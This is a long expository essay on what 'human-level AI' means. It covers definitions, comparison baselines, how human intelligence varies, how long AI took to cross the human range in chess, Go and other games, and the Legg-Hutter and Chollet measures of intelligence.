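# Human-level AI as rough general competence, not a copy of human abilities

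## What "human-level" means and what it leaves out

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that learns and performs roughly as well as humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The term describes overall performance and doesn't usually imply that a machine thinks the way people do or has the same talents and blind spots. A system that calculates far better than any person alive, writes about as well as most people and plans slightly worse can count as human-level, even though no human has ever had that mix of abilities. Similarly, two decathletes can finish level on points with different strengths.

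An *ability profile* is the pattern of a person's or system's strengths and weaknesses across tasks. A machine whose profile matched a person's on every task, limits included, would be a *replica*. Hardly anybody who talks about human-level AI means a replica, but the term can be read that way, which causes a good deal of confusion.

### Neighbouring terms

*Narrow AI* does one kind of task and can't carry the skill over to another. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel, Bach and colleagues, 2012) points out that Deep Blue could not apply its chess skill to any other problem without substantial reprogramming. The paper makes the same criticism of Watson, IBM's quiz machine, which beat two champions at *Jeopardy!* but wrongly answered a question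 about Chicago's airports that any frequent flier could have answered. It likens moving Watson into healthcare to having to perform brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI with broad competence, which means more than a long list of skills. *What is AGI?*, a 2013 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a hypothetical "Kludge AI" that combines the best narrow programs and is terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few. The essay acknowledges that people are also terrible or mediocre at most things, but the Kludge AI would lack the ability to take on fairly arbitrary new problems and to apply what it learned in one field to another.

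Generality is how many kinds of task a system can handle, while level is how well it handles them. Many people nevertheless treat AGI and human-level AI as synonyms, often harmlessly. Morris and colleagues proposed a scale in 2023 that grades generality and level separately. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), its lowest performance grade above zero, "emerging", requires only that a system equal or somewhat outdo an unskilled human. A general system of that grade would be an AGI of sorts but still fall well short of most trained adults. Some people called Gato, a single model that could do many tasks, an AGI, according to AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, though most keep the term for systems with at least human-level general competence. A chess program of ordinary club strength is human-level at chess but not general, because it can only play chess.

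The highest capability level in the AISafety.info glossary is *superintelligence*. The site uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, under which a superintelligence greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains.

### How the phrase came into use

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who helped found AI research in the 1950s, used "human-level AI" as his name for the field's real goal. *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) describes the ultimate effort as writing programs that "can solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as humans". Such programs wouldn't have to resemble the human mind. McCarthy wrote that the mind has a lot of peculiarities, and he wasn't sure anyone was serious about imitating all of them. He also called the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in a typed conversation, one-sided. He thought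 a machine that passes is certainly intelligent, but that a machine could be intelligent without knowing enough about people to impersonate one.

He also wrote that programs might have some abilities that children don't develop until their teens and lack some that two-year-olds have. A child's ability to repeat a long string of digits correlates well with the child's other intellectual abilities. But even an extremely limited computer can do this easily, so we can't infer anything about its other abilities from it.

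In *The Logical Road to Human Level AI*, McCarthy (2005) described two ways to reach human-level AI. Researchers could imitate human neurophysiology, or they could study the problems that the world presents to anything trying to achieve goals in it. McCarthy took the second approach. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) draws a related distinction between *human-like* intelligence, which works by processes comparable to those of people, and *human-level* intelligence, which thinks as well as people do. A system can have either property without the other.

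In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy was flexible about method but insisted that programs cope when nobody has decided in advance which facts matter. One of his examples was an exam question about finding the height of a building with a barometer. The intended answer uses air pressure, but a student may propose to drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the height. Grading such answers takes common sense that no one could have listed beforehand. In *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy complained that researchers were redefining their field to leave such parts of the job to people, sometimes in ways that ruled out human-level AI altogether.

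The 2012 roadmap by Adams and colleagues, which grew out of an October 2009 workshop in Knoxville, joined the two terms into one, "human-level artificial general intelligence". The goal was a system that could learn, replicate and possibly exceed human performance across the full breadth of cognitive abilities. "Replicate" does not seem to mean "copy exactly" here. One of the seven test scenarios places a robot or virtual agent in a preschool, where the group wanted it to show cognitive behaviour similar to a child's, though in a different kind of body. They said outright that they were not aiming for precise imitation. They took their practical target from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field, who tied human-level AI to the automation of most paid work.

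The group listed 14 broad areas of competence and called the list intuitive, because a precise one was beyond the science of the day. Human intelligence was also an awkward standard to use, because it is neither completely general, like the idealised agents of mathematical theory, nor specialised, like ordinary software. People are good at the kinds of environment in which people develop. The group did have at least one firm requirement, the ability to form a new concept when the situation called for one. It would have hesitated to call a system without that ability human-level, even if the system answered questions vastly better than Watson.

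Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, tried to avoid the phrase "human-level intelligence" because they found the notion elusive and it provoked resistance. When they polled some 550 experts in 2012 and 2013 about when AI might reach that level, they used the term "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they couldn't say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later regretted leaving "most" unexplained, because it can mean most of the professions on a list or the professions that most working people do. These tests differ because workers are concentrated in a few common occupations.

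Müller and Bostrom had avoided the phrase "human-level", but AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* presents the answers to their survey as dates for "human-level AI". It takes the wording "human-level machine intelligence" from Bostrom's 2014 book. Apparently people want a word for this, and "human-level" is the one they use.

### "Approximately", and what it has to cover

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has published one of the more careful attempts to define human-level AI: "AI which can reproduce everything a human can do, approximately" (AI Impacts, 2014). Without "approximately", a machine that failed at one obscure human skill would not qualify, however good it was at everything else. But the word does not settle what the approximation may omit, and most of the AI Impacts page is about that question.

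Human-level AI does not need to look human. Definitions commonly require it to have a person's economically valuable skills, though for some purposes a much smaller set matters, such as the skills needed for further AI research. It also does not need to satisfy customers who want a human. If a few diners insist on human waiters, a machine that can otherwise do the work of waiting tables still meets the standard.

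It is harder to say how good the AI's work must be. Suppose AI replaces every hairdresser, and its haircuts are very cheap but slightly worse in some respects. If this AI doesn't count as human-level, then machines could replace all human workers without ever reaching human level. If it does count, the standard seems to be that buyers prefer the machine's product to a person's, and many ordinary machines met that standard long ago.

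An AI that reproduces a person's work for ten billion dollars a year matches human ability but is no use to an employer. AI Impacts distinguishes human-level *at any cost* from human-level *at human cost*. The first matters for how people would react to such a machine, or for whether it would use illicit means to acquire resources, while the second matters for jobs and economic growth.

AI Impacts also considered defining human-level AI as "competitive with a human", with some superhuman talents and some missing skills. It rejected that definition because companies will pay more for some machines than for a person, so a microscope might count as superhuman. It settled on AI at least as good as a human. If that standard were applied to every mental skill separately, the first machine to meet it would be much better than people at many of them. The microscope example is a fair objection to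 measuring level by market value, but a much weaker one to "roughly as well as humans across a wide range of tasks", because a microscope does one thing. The AISafety.info glossary uses a similarly loose definition, which includes any AI that can solve most of the cognitive problems an average human can solve.

The wording of such definitions matters a great deal. The expert surveys of 2016 and 2022 kept the term "high-level machine intelligence" but changed the test to require that unaided machines "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A machine could comfortably meet Müller and Bostrom's standard and still fall far short of this one.

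### The case against the phrase

Some writers on AI alignment reject the similar term "human-equivalent" because it suggests a human balance of abilities, such as a machine about as good as a person at both conversation and arithmetic. Such a machine is unlikely, since any computer able to hold a conversation could do long division much faster than a person. "Par-human" is a clearer term for ability in a single domain. It describes a system that would win some contests against a human opponent and lose others, without suggesting what the system can do in other domains.

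"Human-level" has much the same fault, and some would drop it too. It derails conversations, because somebody objects that machines won't have a human mix of talents and the original question gets lost. It also suggests a single scale with an important line across it. Human ability covers a wide span, and passing the median person marks no special change in how dangerous a machine is. A system can be dangerous without being any good at composing music. A critic can also always dismiss a strong system by naming a task it fails, or by comparing it with the world's best expert in each field, a standard no person meets. And because the phrase leaves intelligence so vague, listeners may think it refers to consciousness, which they believe all people share but which has little to do with what the machine can do.

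*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues formally that "performs at the level of a human" has no well-defined reference point, because people differ by education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks or way of adding up abilities. Humans also aren't fully general problem-solvers. On this view, "human-level" is a sociological comparison, unfit to serve as a definition in a theory. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes the related definitions of AGI and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. Others prefer terms based on consequences, such as "transformative AI", which means AI powerful enough to transform society, whatever its profile of abilities.

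These are good reasons to choose another word for some purposes. Someone worried about a particular danger should name the ability that creates it. But the substitutes describe other things, such as how fast a system adapts or how much it changes the economy, and people will still want to know whether it can do what people can do.

A vague term can still be useful. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy points out that nobody can say exactly which rocks belong to Mount Everest, yet it is true that Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay climbed it in 1953. He was writing about the concepts that programs need, but the same reasoning applies to the term "human-level AI". Deep Blue was not a human-level AI on any reading, but in borderline cases a speaker has to say more about what they mean.

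### Which humans, which abilities, which rule

Judging whether a system is human-level requires three choices: which people to compare it with, which abilities to count, and how to combine the results into one verdict (the *combination rule*). Current definitions differ considerably on these choices or leave them open. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) compares some company definitions of AGI, which the table lists along with the definitions above.

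| Definition | Which humans | Which abilities | What the system must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | a typical human | professions | match in most |
| Expert surveys of 2016 and 2022 | human workers | every task | do all of them better and more cheaply |
| AISafety.info | an average human | cognitive problems | solve most |
| OpenAI (2018) | "humans" | economically valuable work | outperform in most |
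| Google DeepMind (2025) | "humans" | cognitive tasks | match in most |

The unqualified word "humans" is the most open to interpretation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets AGI at roughly the median individual performance of people today, whereas *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at what well-educated individuals can often do. A system could meet the first standard but not the second. If a definition names no group, someone claiming that a system meets it can choose a favorable comparison group without saying so. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats this as the decisive weakness of definitions that rest on outperforming humans.

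The choice of which abilities to count can also go unnoticed. *A Definition of AGI* deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch because it aims to measure the mind, not the body. Other people require a robot that can enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that ranking mental work above physical work is a value judgement, even if it looks technical, and that those who make it should say so.

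The result also depends on the combination rule. Take the system from the beginning, which calculates superbly, writes about as well as most people and plans slightly worse. Suppose everyone agrees on the comparison group and on those three abilities. If the system must match people at everything, it fails because of its planning. If it must match them at most things, it passes with two out of three. If the rule is a plain average, it passes easily, and it would still pass even if its planning were very poor, because its calculation scores would offset the planning scores.

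## Which humans set the level

People share a level, in a loose sense, if the differences among them are small compared with the differences between them and everything else. An ordinary doorway is built for humans in this sense, although some people have to stoop and others have half a metre to spare. "As well as a human" could set a similarly loose standard for mental ability, but adults vary widely. One person speaks six languages and gets lost in her own town, while her neighbour can rebuild an engine but has never finished a novel. Whether such differences are comparatively small depends heavily on what one measures.

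### Two meanings of intelligence

The word "intelligence" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. One is the capacity to learn a huge variety of skills that nobody is born with. Nearly all people have this capacity, and other animals lack it. Beavers build dams by instinct, whereas almost any adult human can learn to read, drive a car and keep a budget, none of which humans evolved to do.

The other meaning concerns differences among people. Someone who does well on one mental test tends to do fairly well on others, even seemingly unrelated ones, such as tests of vocabulary and of mentally rotating shapes. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in the early 1900s and proposed a common factor behind it. The *g factor* is the statistical factor that summarises these positive correlations, and an IQ score is an estimate of it. The reference entry *general intelligence* treats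 the first meaning as separate from both IQ and the g factor.

The g factor and IQ scores describe how people differ in ability, which is separate from how capable people are in general. If a town consisted of exact copies of one clever woman, all with the same upbringing, their test scores would differ only by luck. There would be no correlations to summarise and so no g factor, yet they could all still learn calculus. Similarly, if everyone on Earth became able to learn twice as fast, the average IQ would still be 100 once the test publishers updated their norms.

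IQ tests rank people on the assumption that they all have the shared capacity. This assumption is safe for people but not for machines, as McCarthy's example of repeating digits showed. A system needs something like the shared capacity to be a candidate for human-level AI at all, and the differences among people matter when we decide where in the human range to set the bar.

### Yudkowsky's scale

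Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks the range of human intelligence is tiny. In *My Childhood Role Model*, from Read the Sequences, he says people usually picture intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein, because those are the minds they deal with. His own line puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end, with the two humans close together, and continues far to the right. He writes that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two humans apart, and that our descendants may not see much difference either.

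Cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw this diagram at a 2006 conference and said that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky was astonished. He attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap, since he had grown up on science fiction about planet-sized minds, though he admitted that fiction is not evidence.

His evidence is anatomical. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Einstein may have had some minor genetic advantages, but the two brains have nearly the same design, while a chimpanzee's differs much more. So distances on this scale represent differences in brain design.

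### Why people share the same mental machinery

In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Yudkowsky (2008) uses evolutionary biology to explain why people have such similar brain designs even though they differ in many genes. Complicated organs need many genes that work together, and evolution assembles them one gene at a time. If gene B only helps a creature that already has gene A, B gives little advantage until A is common. So A spreads through nearly the whole population first, then B, then whatever depends on B.

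A complex adaptation is unlikely to exist in only a few lucky individuals. Suppose it needs six genes, and one person in ten carries each of them independently. The chance that a given person has all six is one in a million. The genes would so rarely help their carriers that selection would not make them more common. Even a person with the full set would pass only about half of it to each child. Yudkowsky compares human differences to those among birds, which all have wings even though some have slightly smoother feathers than others.

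The scholarly version of the argument comes from the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*. They compare an organism to a car engine. The colour of the radiator hose makes no difference, and the engine can tolerate a part that works slightly better or worse than usual. But a radically different part stops the engine unless the other parts change to suit it, and random mutation almost never produces a whole set of matching changes. They therefore expect inherited differences among people to be mostly differences of degree within a shared design. Stomachs, for example, vary in size and shape, but virtually everyone has one, with the same basic structure and connections to other organs.

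Tooby and Cosmides think disease explains much of why people differ in so many genes. Parasites breed so fast that they can adapt to one host's body chemistry within the host's lifetime, and they would then be ready to infect anyone with the same chemistry. Sexual reproduction gives each child a new mixture of genes. Tooby and Cosmides compare people to three houses with identical floor plans, built of wood, brick and stone. Termites from the wooden house can't eat the other two, but a visitor would find the rooms in the same places.

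A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that gene B can spread when only a fifth of the population has gene A, as long as B does no harm without it, so "nearly universal" is too strong a condition for B to start spreading. The same commenter noted that selection can keep several versions of a gene in circulation indefinitely, because a version that protects against disease may help most when it is rare. Tooby and Cosmides accept and rely on this kind of selection, but they think it produces different proteins, not different organs. Another commenter mentioned face blindness, which may affect 2% of people and went unnoticed for a long time because people who have it find ways around it. It is a real gap in one ability, but it looks more like a fault in the common design than a different design.

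I find the basic argument convincing as a claim about design.

 It tells us much less about how well people perform.

### Similar brains, unequal results

Runners have nearly identical bodies, but according to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, the fastest are about twice as fast as mediocre runners over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile. The page also collects evidence that mental skills vary at least as much. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones, who were also the most numerous. In one year's Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The researchers and the entrants were all already good enough to be in their field.

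It's not clear how much of this reflects general mental ability. As AI Impacts acknowledges, training, character and specialised talents may explain a lot of it. Output can also exaggerate differences in ability, since a slightly better mathematician may finish a proof that another has to abandon. Still, people with almost the same brain design can evidently get very different results.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) that an AI could reach the level of the least able adult without passing Einstein soon afterwards, although Yudkowsky's scale may suggest otherwise. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some go at hundreds of miles per hour and others barely crawl. A slow one may only have a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to fix because nearly all the design work is already done. An amateur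 whose home-made car is nearly as fast as the slowest of them still has all of that work to do, and so can't assume it will soon catch up with the fastest.

People may differ in the same way. Every generation brings new harmful mutations, and selection removes them only gradually, so we should expect people to vary in intelligence however easy or hard it is to design a better brain. Grace adds that dead people's brains also closely resemble living ones, yet AI surpassed the dead long ago without quickly reaching the level of the living. A reader objected that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters. Grace agreed that this difference was important and said it was her point, since superficial similarity in structure isn't enough.

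The gap between two people can mean at least three things: how different their brains are, how differently they perform, and how much work it would take to get a machine from one person's level to the other's. Yudkowsky makes a good case that the difference in brains is small, but claims about the other two need separate evidence.

### How long machines took to cross the human range

AI Impacts has estimated how long machines took to get from weak to top human performance in several tasks.

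| Task | Weak human level | Top human level | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 years |
| English draughts (checkers) | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (high professional) | about 20 years |
| ImageNet image classification | untrained person | trained person | 3 years |

The chess dates come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), which uses Elo ratings, a measure of playing strength based on results. A beginner is rated about 800 and an average player about 1500, and the highest human rating on record was 2882. The program Rybka reached 2902 in 2006. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't prove it was the stronger player overall. The starting date is less certain, because it comes from a diagram in a 1999 book that gives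 no source.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the end of the crossing to 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. Within months, a newer version won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten him. The start date is partly an informed guess because early Go programs didn't play in human tournaments.

The 38-year figure for draughts also has problems. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) relies mostly on Wikipedia and calls the data somewhat unreliable. The program Chinook never beat Marion Tinsley, and became champion in 1994 when he withdrew because of cancer after six draws. If the program of the late 1950s was weaker than it seems, AI took at least 33 years to cross the human range, rather than 38.

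AI had not fully crossed the human range at StarCraft by 2018. Korzekwa (2020) lists that year as the end of the range because DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional, but he claims only that it played at a broadly high professional level. The comparison also depends on whether the program may give commands faster than a human hand can. Some players were still better than AlphaStar in October 2019, when it could beat 99.8% of them, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019).

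These long crossings count against the idea that machines always pass through the human range quickly. But four of the five tasks are games, and AI Impacts warned that slow progress might be less common elsewhere. On ImageNet, which AI Impacts (2020) reports alongside the games, the crossing was much faster, though the range there runs only from untrained to trained people. *Jeopardy!* falls in between. Machines took two or three years to get from the lower end of champion level to beating the best players, and AI Impacts guesses that crossing the whole human range would have taken at least a decade.

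The choice of starting point can change the answer. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) points out that Go programs went from never having won a professional game to beating a world champion in six months, but had needed about twenty years to get there from the level of children playing under heavy handicaps. The human range therefore looks narrow when measured from professionals to champions, and wide when measured from beginners. For the same reason, the date of "human-level chess" could be anywhere from 1957 to 2006, depending on which humans are meant.

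Practice also accounts for much of the gap between a beginner and a champion. A typical adult who trained hard at Go for years would end up far above a beginner, though probably well below Ke Jie. So the games data measure how far apart people are once some have trained and others haven't, but don't directly test whether people have similar capacities to learn. Adults could share a powerful ability to learn and still have very unequal skills, because they have used it to learn different things.

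Both sides of this dispute also tend to rank minds on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* objects to this assumption, which even the idea of exponentially growing intelligence depends on. A single scale is a tolerable simplification for people because their abilities correlate, but it still hides a lot, as simple arithmetic shows.

### Hardly anyone is average at everything

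Most adults would fail a standard that required them to match the median adult on each of ten mental abilities. Half of all adults reach the median on any one ability, but far fewer reach it on all ten.

If the abilities were independent, the answer would be ½ multiplied by itself ten times, which is 1/1024, or about 0.1% of people.

Real abilities are correlated, as the g factor shows. Suppose the scores are jointly normal (roughly, they follow bell curves both separately and in combination) and every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5. The answer is then exactly 1/11, or about 9%.

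In the proof, a person's score on ability *i* is (G + Sᵢ)/√2, where G is a general part that counts towards all ten abilities and Sᵢ is a part specific to that one. G and the ten S's are independent draws from the same standard bell curve, which has a median of zero, so every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5. The person is above the median on ability *i* when Sᵢ is greater than −G, and above it on all ten when −G is smaller than every S. Because the curve is symmetric about zero, −G and the ten S's are also eleven independent draws from it. Each is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance that −G is the smallest, and the person is above the median on all ten abilities, is 1 in 11.

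By the same reasoning, about 9% of people are below the median on all ten abilities, and 82% are above it on some and below it on others. A machine that scored exactly at the median on every ability would therefore beat most people on some abilities and lose to them on others.

A bar of "average at everything" on a list of ten abilities excludes about 91% of adults if we generously assume correlations of 0.5 between abilities, and 99.9% if we assume none. For half of all adults to clear the bar on every ability, it would have to drop to about the 14th percentile with correlations of 0.5, or to about the 7th with none. A longer list excludes more people. With twenty abilities and correlations of 0.5, only 1 person in 21 is above the median on all of them.

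The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, and more people would pass if it were higher. But unless the abilities are almost perfectly correlated, most adults will fail because they are below the median on at least one of them. A critic who disqualifies a system for being below the human median on one broad ability is therefore applying a standard considerably higher than "as good as a typical person".

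### Two baselines from Google DeepMind

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed two rather different ones.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates AI systems against percentiles of adults who have the skill in question. To judge a system's written English, for example, one would compare it only with people who are literate and fluent in English. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

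Comparing AI with the median person who has a skill sets a harder standard than it seems to. If one adult in five can program, and all of them program better than the people who never learned, the median programmer is at the 90th percentile of all adults. If only one adult in a thousand has a skill, the median person among them is better at it than 99.95% of adults.

A general system has to reach its grade on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. If the list of tasks includes many specialised skills, even a "Competent" general system would be broader than any person, since no one has trained in most skills. The standard is much more ordinary if the list consists of everyday tasks, such as following a conversation or remembering an appointment, because nearly everyone counts as skilled at those.

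Morris and colleagues think that "Competent", the median of skilled adults, best matches many existing definitions of AGI, but that "Exceptional", the top 1%, better fits OpenAI's definition, which is based on economically valuable work. On this reading, the two kinds of definition set different levels, though both compare machines with "humans" or "people".

The second proposal shares several authors with the first. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to a high-school degree in the United States. The sample is broad in order to show the full range of human ability. It includes only adults with this much schooling because real-world situations call for knowledge that people usually develop fully only in adulthood, often through formal education.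 This standard is lower and broader than the "well-educated" adult of *A Definition of AGI*, and it doesn't require people to be trained in each skill.

The people and the system would do the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and access to tools. The tasks cover ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. For each faculty, the researchers would calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms, which would give a profile of its abilities relative to real people.

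In describing three possible profiles, Burnell and colleagues write that a system below the median on even one faculty "shows significant cognitive weaknesses". By the arithmetic above, ten people in eleven would fit this description if correlations were 0.5. The description makes more sense for a system far below the median, which might well fail at things that most people can do.

Their second profile is above the median on all ten faculties, which they say shows that a system can match at least half of the sample. This is right for each faculty separately, but only about 9% of people would score above the median on all ten. The third profile is at the 99th percentile on all ten. On the same assumptions, roughly one person in 100,000 would manage that, so a sample of a few thousand would probably include nobody who did.

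Under this proposal, nobody would have to assume a correlation. The researchers could count how many people in the sample are above the median on everything and publish that figure next to the system's profile. Readers could then see whether a weakness in the machine is unusual by human standards.

The right human baseline depends on the purpose. A hospital considering a machine to read X-rays needs to compare it with radiologists, because the average high-school graduate can't read X-rays. A broad sample of adults is more useful for testing whether a system has the all-round competence of an ordinary adult.

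### Is "human" a comparator at all?

*The Relativity of AGI* denies that "human" is a well-defined comparator. It argues that statements about AGI are undefined, rather than false, until somebody specifies the tasks, how often each kind of task comes up, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use. The term "human-level" specifies none of these. For example, it doesn't specify whether the human gets a calculator or a week to think, and without such details the comparison has no definite result.

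The objection that people vary in ability works against the term "human-level" used on its own. It is much weaker against a baseline of the kind that Burnell and colleagues propose, which specifies who the people were, what they had to do, and under what conditions. We can then say that a system outperformed 60% of those people on those tasks, a definite claim that others could test. Blood pressure also varies between people, and doctors can still say how a patient's compares with that of a stated group.

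A "demographically representative" sample has to represent a particular population, and adults in one country may differ from adults in another in schooling, language and familiarity with tests. The baseline also needs a date. AI Impacts suspects that the record chess rating of 2882 is higher than it would have been without chess programs, since top players now learn from them. If people improve by working with machines, a system could match the humans of one year and, without changing, fall behind those of a later year.

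*The Relativity of AGI* also objects that humans aren't fully general themselves, and a better sample would not remove that objection. It is a good reason not to use "human-level" to mean "able to solve any problem", but the usual meaning of human-level AI never required more breadth than people have.

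## Learning and performing across domains

A typical adult can already do many things and can learn to do many others. These two abilities usually go together in people, but a machine can have one without the other. The hypothetical Kludge AI, a bundle of narrow programs, has skills but can't learn new ones, while a newly switched-on system that learns extremely well might not be able to do anything yet. Most accounts of human-level AI require both abilities, though they weight them differently.

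### Nilsson's employment test

The paid-work standard that the 2012 roadmap took from Nils Nilsson dates from 2005. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* quotes him as saying that human-level systems "should be able to perform the tasks for which humans get paid". Nilsson called this the employment test. The sample jobs in his lecture slides include meeting planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and roofer's helper.

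The test measures only what a system can do, so a large enough collection of special-purpose programs, one for each occupation, could in principle pass it. Nilsson preferred a general-purpose system that people could educate to do one job after another. The ability to learn has a practical advantage, because jobs keep changing. When a receptionist gets a new phone system or a financial examiner gets new rules, an engineer has to update any program that can't learn.

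Ben Goertzel's "robot college student test", which MIRI lists as probably easier than Nilsson's, tests learning more directly. The robot has to enrol at a university, take classes in the same way as everyone else and get its degree. But a system could still pass the exams easily without learning anything in class if it knew the whole syllabus before it arrived.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts very quickly but makes mistakes that any adult would avoid. They think disagreement over this question is about how much time to allow. Someone who solves a hard problem immediately may just have seen it before, while someone given unlimited time may have tried every possible answer, which takes patience but not much intelligence. They therefore take intelligence to be the ability to adapt and learn as quickly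 as the problem permits.

### A measure that leaves humans out

Legg and Hutter turned this idea into a formula. They start from an informal definition, on which intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that takes actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. After each action the agent receives an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well it is doing. Its measured intelligence is:

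Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | the agent |
| μ | one environment, such as a game or a puzzle |
| E | all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(π, μ) | the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment |
| K(μ) | the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it |
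| 2^(−K(μ)) | the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity |
| Υ(π) | the agent's universal intelligence |

An environment that takes ten more bits to describe therefore counts about a thousand times less. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an IQ test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. A more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would earn no marks. Agents that expect simple patterns should do well on average, so simple environments get most of the weight.

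The agent doesn't know in advance which environment it is in, so it has to learn while its rewards already count in the formula. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent gets a reward whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time, and the available reward halves every round. An agent that gets nothing in the first three rounds that offer a reward has lost seven-eighths of the total available.

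Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. It plays chess superbly, but chess is complicated enough to have a tiny weight, and Deep Blue scores almost nothing on anything else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well and usually repeats the best one. This program would lose every game of chess but still score higher, because it can learn simple regularities almost anywhere.

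Legg and Hutter deliberately left humans out of the formula, since an IQ score only places someone within a group of people, and such a scale would be awkward for machines that might differ from each other by many orders of magnitude. The formula therefore can't tell us what counts as "human-level" unless we know what a person scores, and nobody does. Legg and Hutter expected people to manage the very simple environments, but they weren't sure about the rest, because much of the brain is specialised for handling input from human senses. They even wondered whether a person would score much higher than some existing learning programs.

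The measure has other problems. No computer can calculate K exactly, so a practical test can only approximate the score. Legg and Veness (2011) set out to do this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the focus on decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection is serious because the razor supplies all the weights. A machine could also score well by mastering millions of tiny abstract environments that no one will ever encounter, without being any help to the meeting planner.

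### Chollet's definition

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) returns to humans as the reference point. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, was mainly worried about how easily developers can "buy" skill, either by building in what they already know about a task or by supplying endless training data. He describes a program that stores every situation it has met with a good response to each, and copies the response from whichever stored situation looks most similar to the current one. With enough examples it could master any video game, but it would have almost no ability to handle anything new.

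Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have a general ability to learn. A chess program's skill is no evidence of other abilities, and the same is true of repeating digits in McCarthy's example. Chollet thinks this explains why people stop calling a feat intelligent once a machine has done it. The feat was only ever evidence of intelligence in humans, so critics who accuse these people of moving the goalposts are mistaken.

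He defines the intelligence of a system as its efficiency at acquiring skills over a chosen range of tasks, allowing for priors (what it knew at the start), experience, and how far the tasks require it to go beyond what it practised. For each task, the full formula comes down roughly to this:

(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (priors + experience)

We then weight the result by how much we value the task and average over all the tasks in the range. Suppose two systems become equally good at the same new game. Both started with a fifth of the information needed to play well. One took in another fifth from playing, while the other took in three-fifths. The denominators are 0.4 and 0.8, so the faster learner scores twice as high on this task, even though both now play equally well.

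Experience here means relevant information that is new to the learner, not hours of practice. If one learner gets everything it needs from the first ten lessons of a course and another needs all hundred, the faster learner isn't penalised for sitting through the other ninety.

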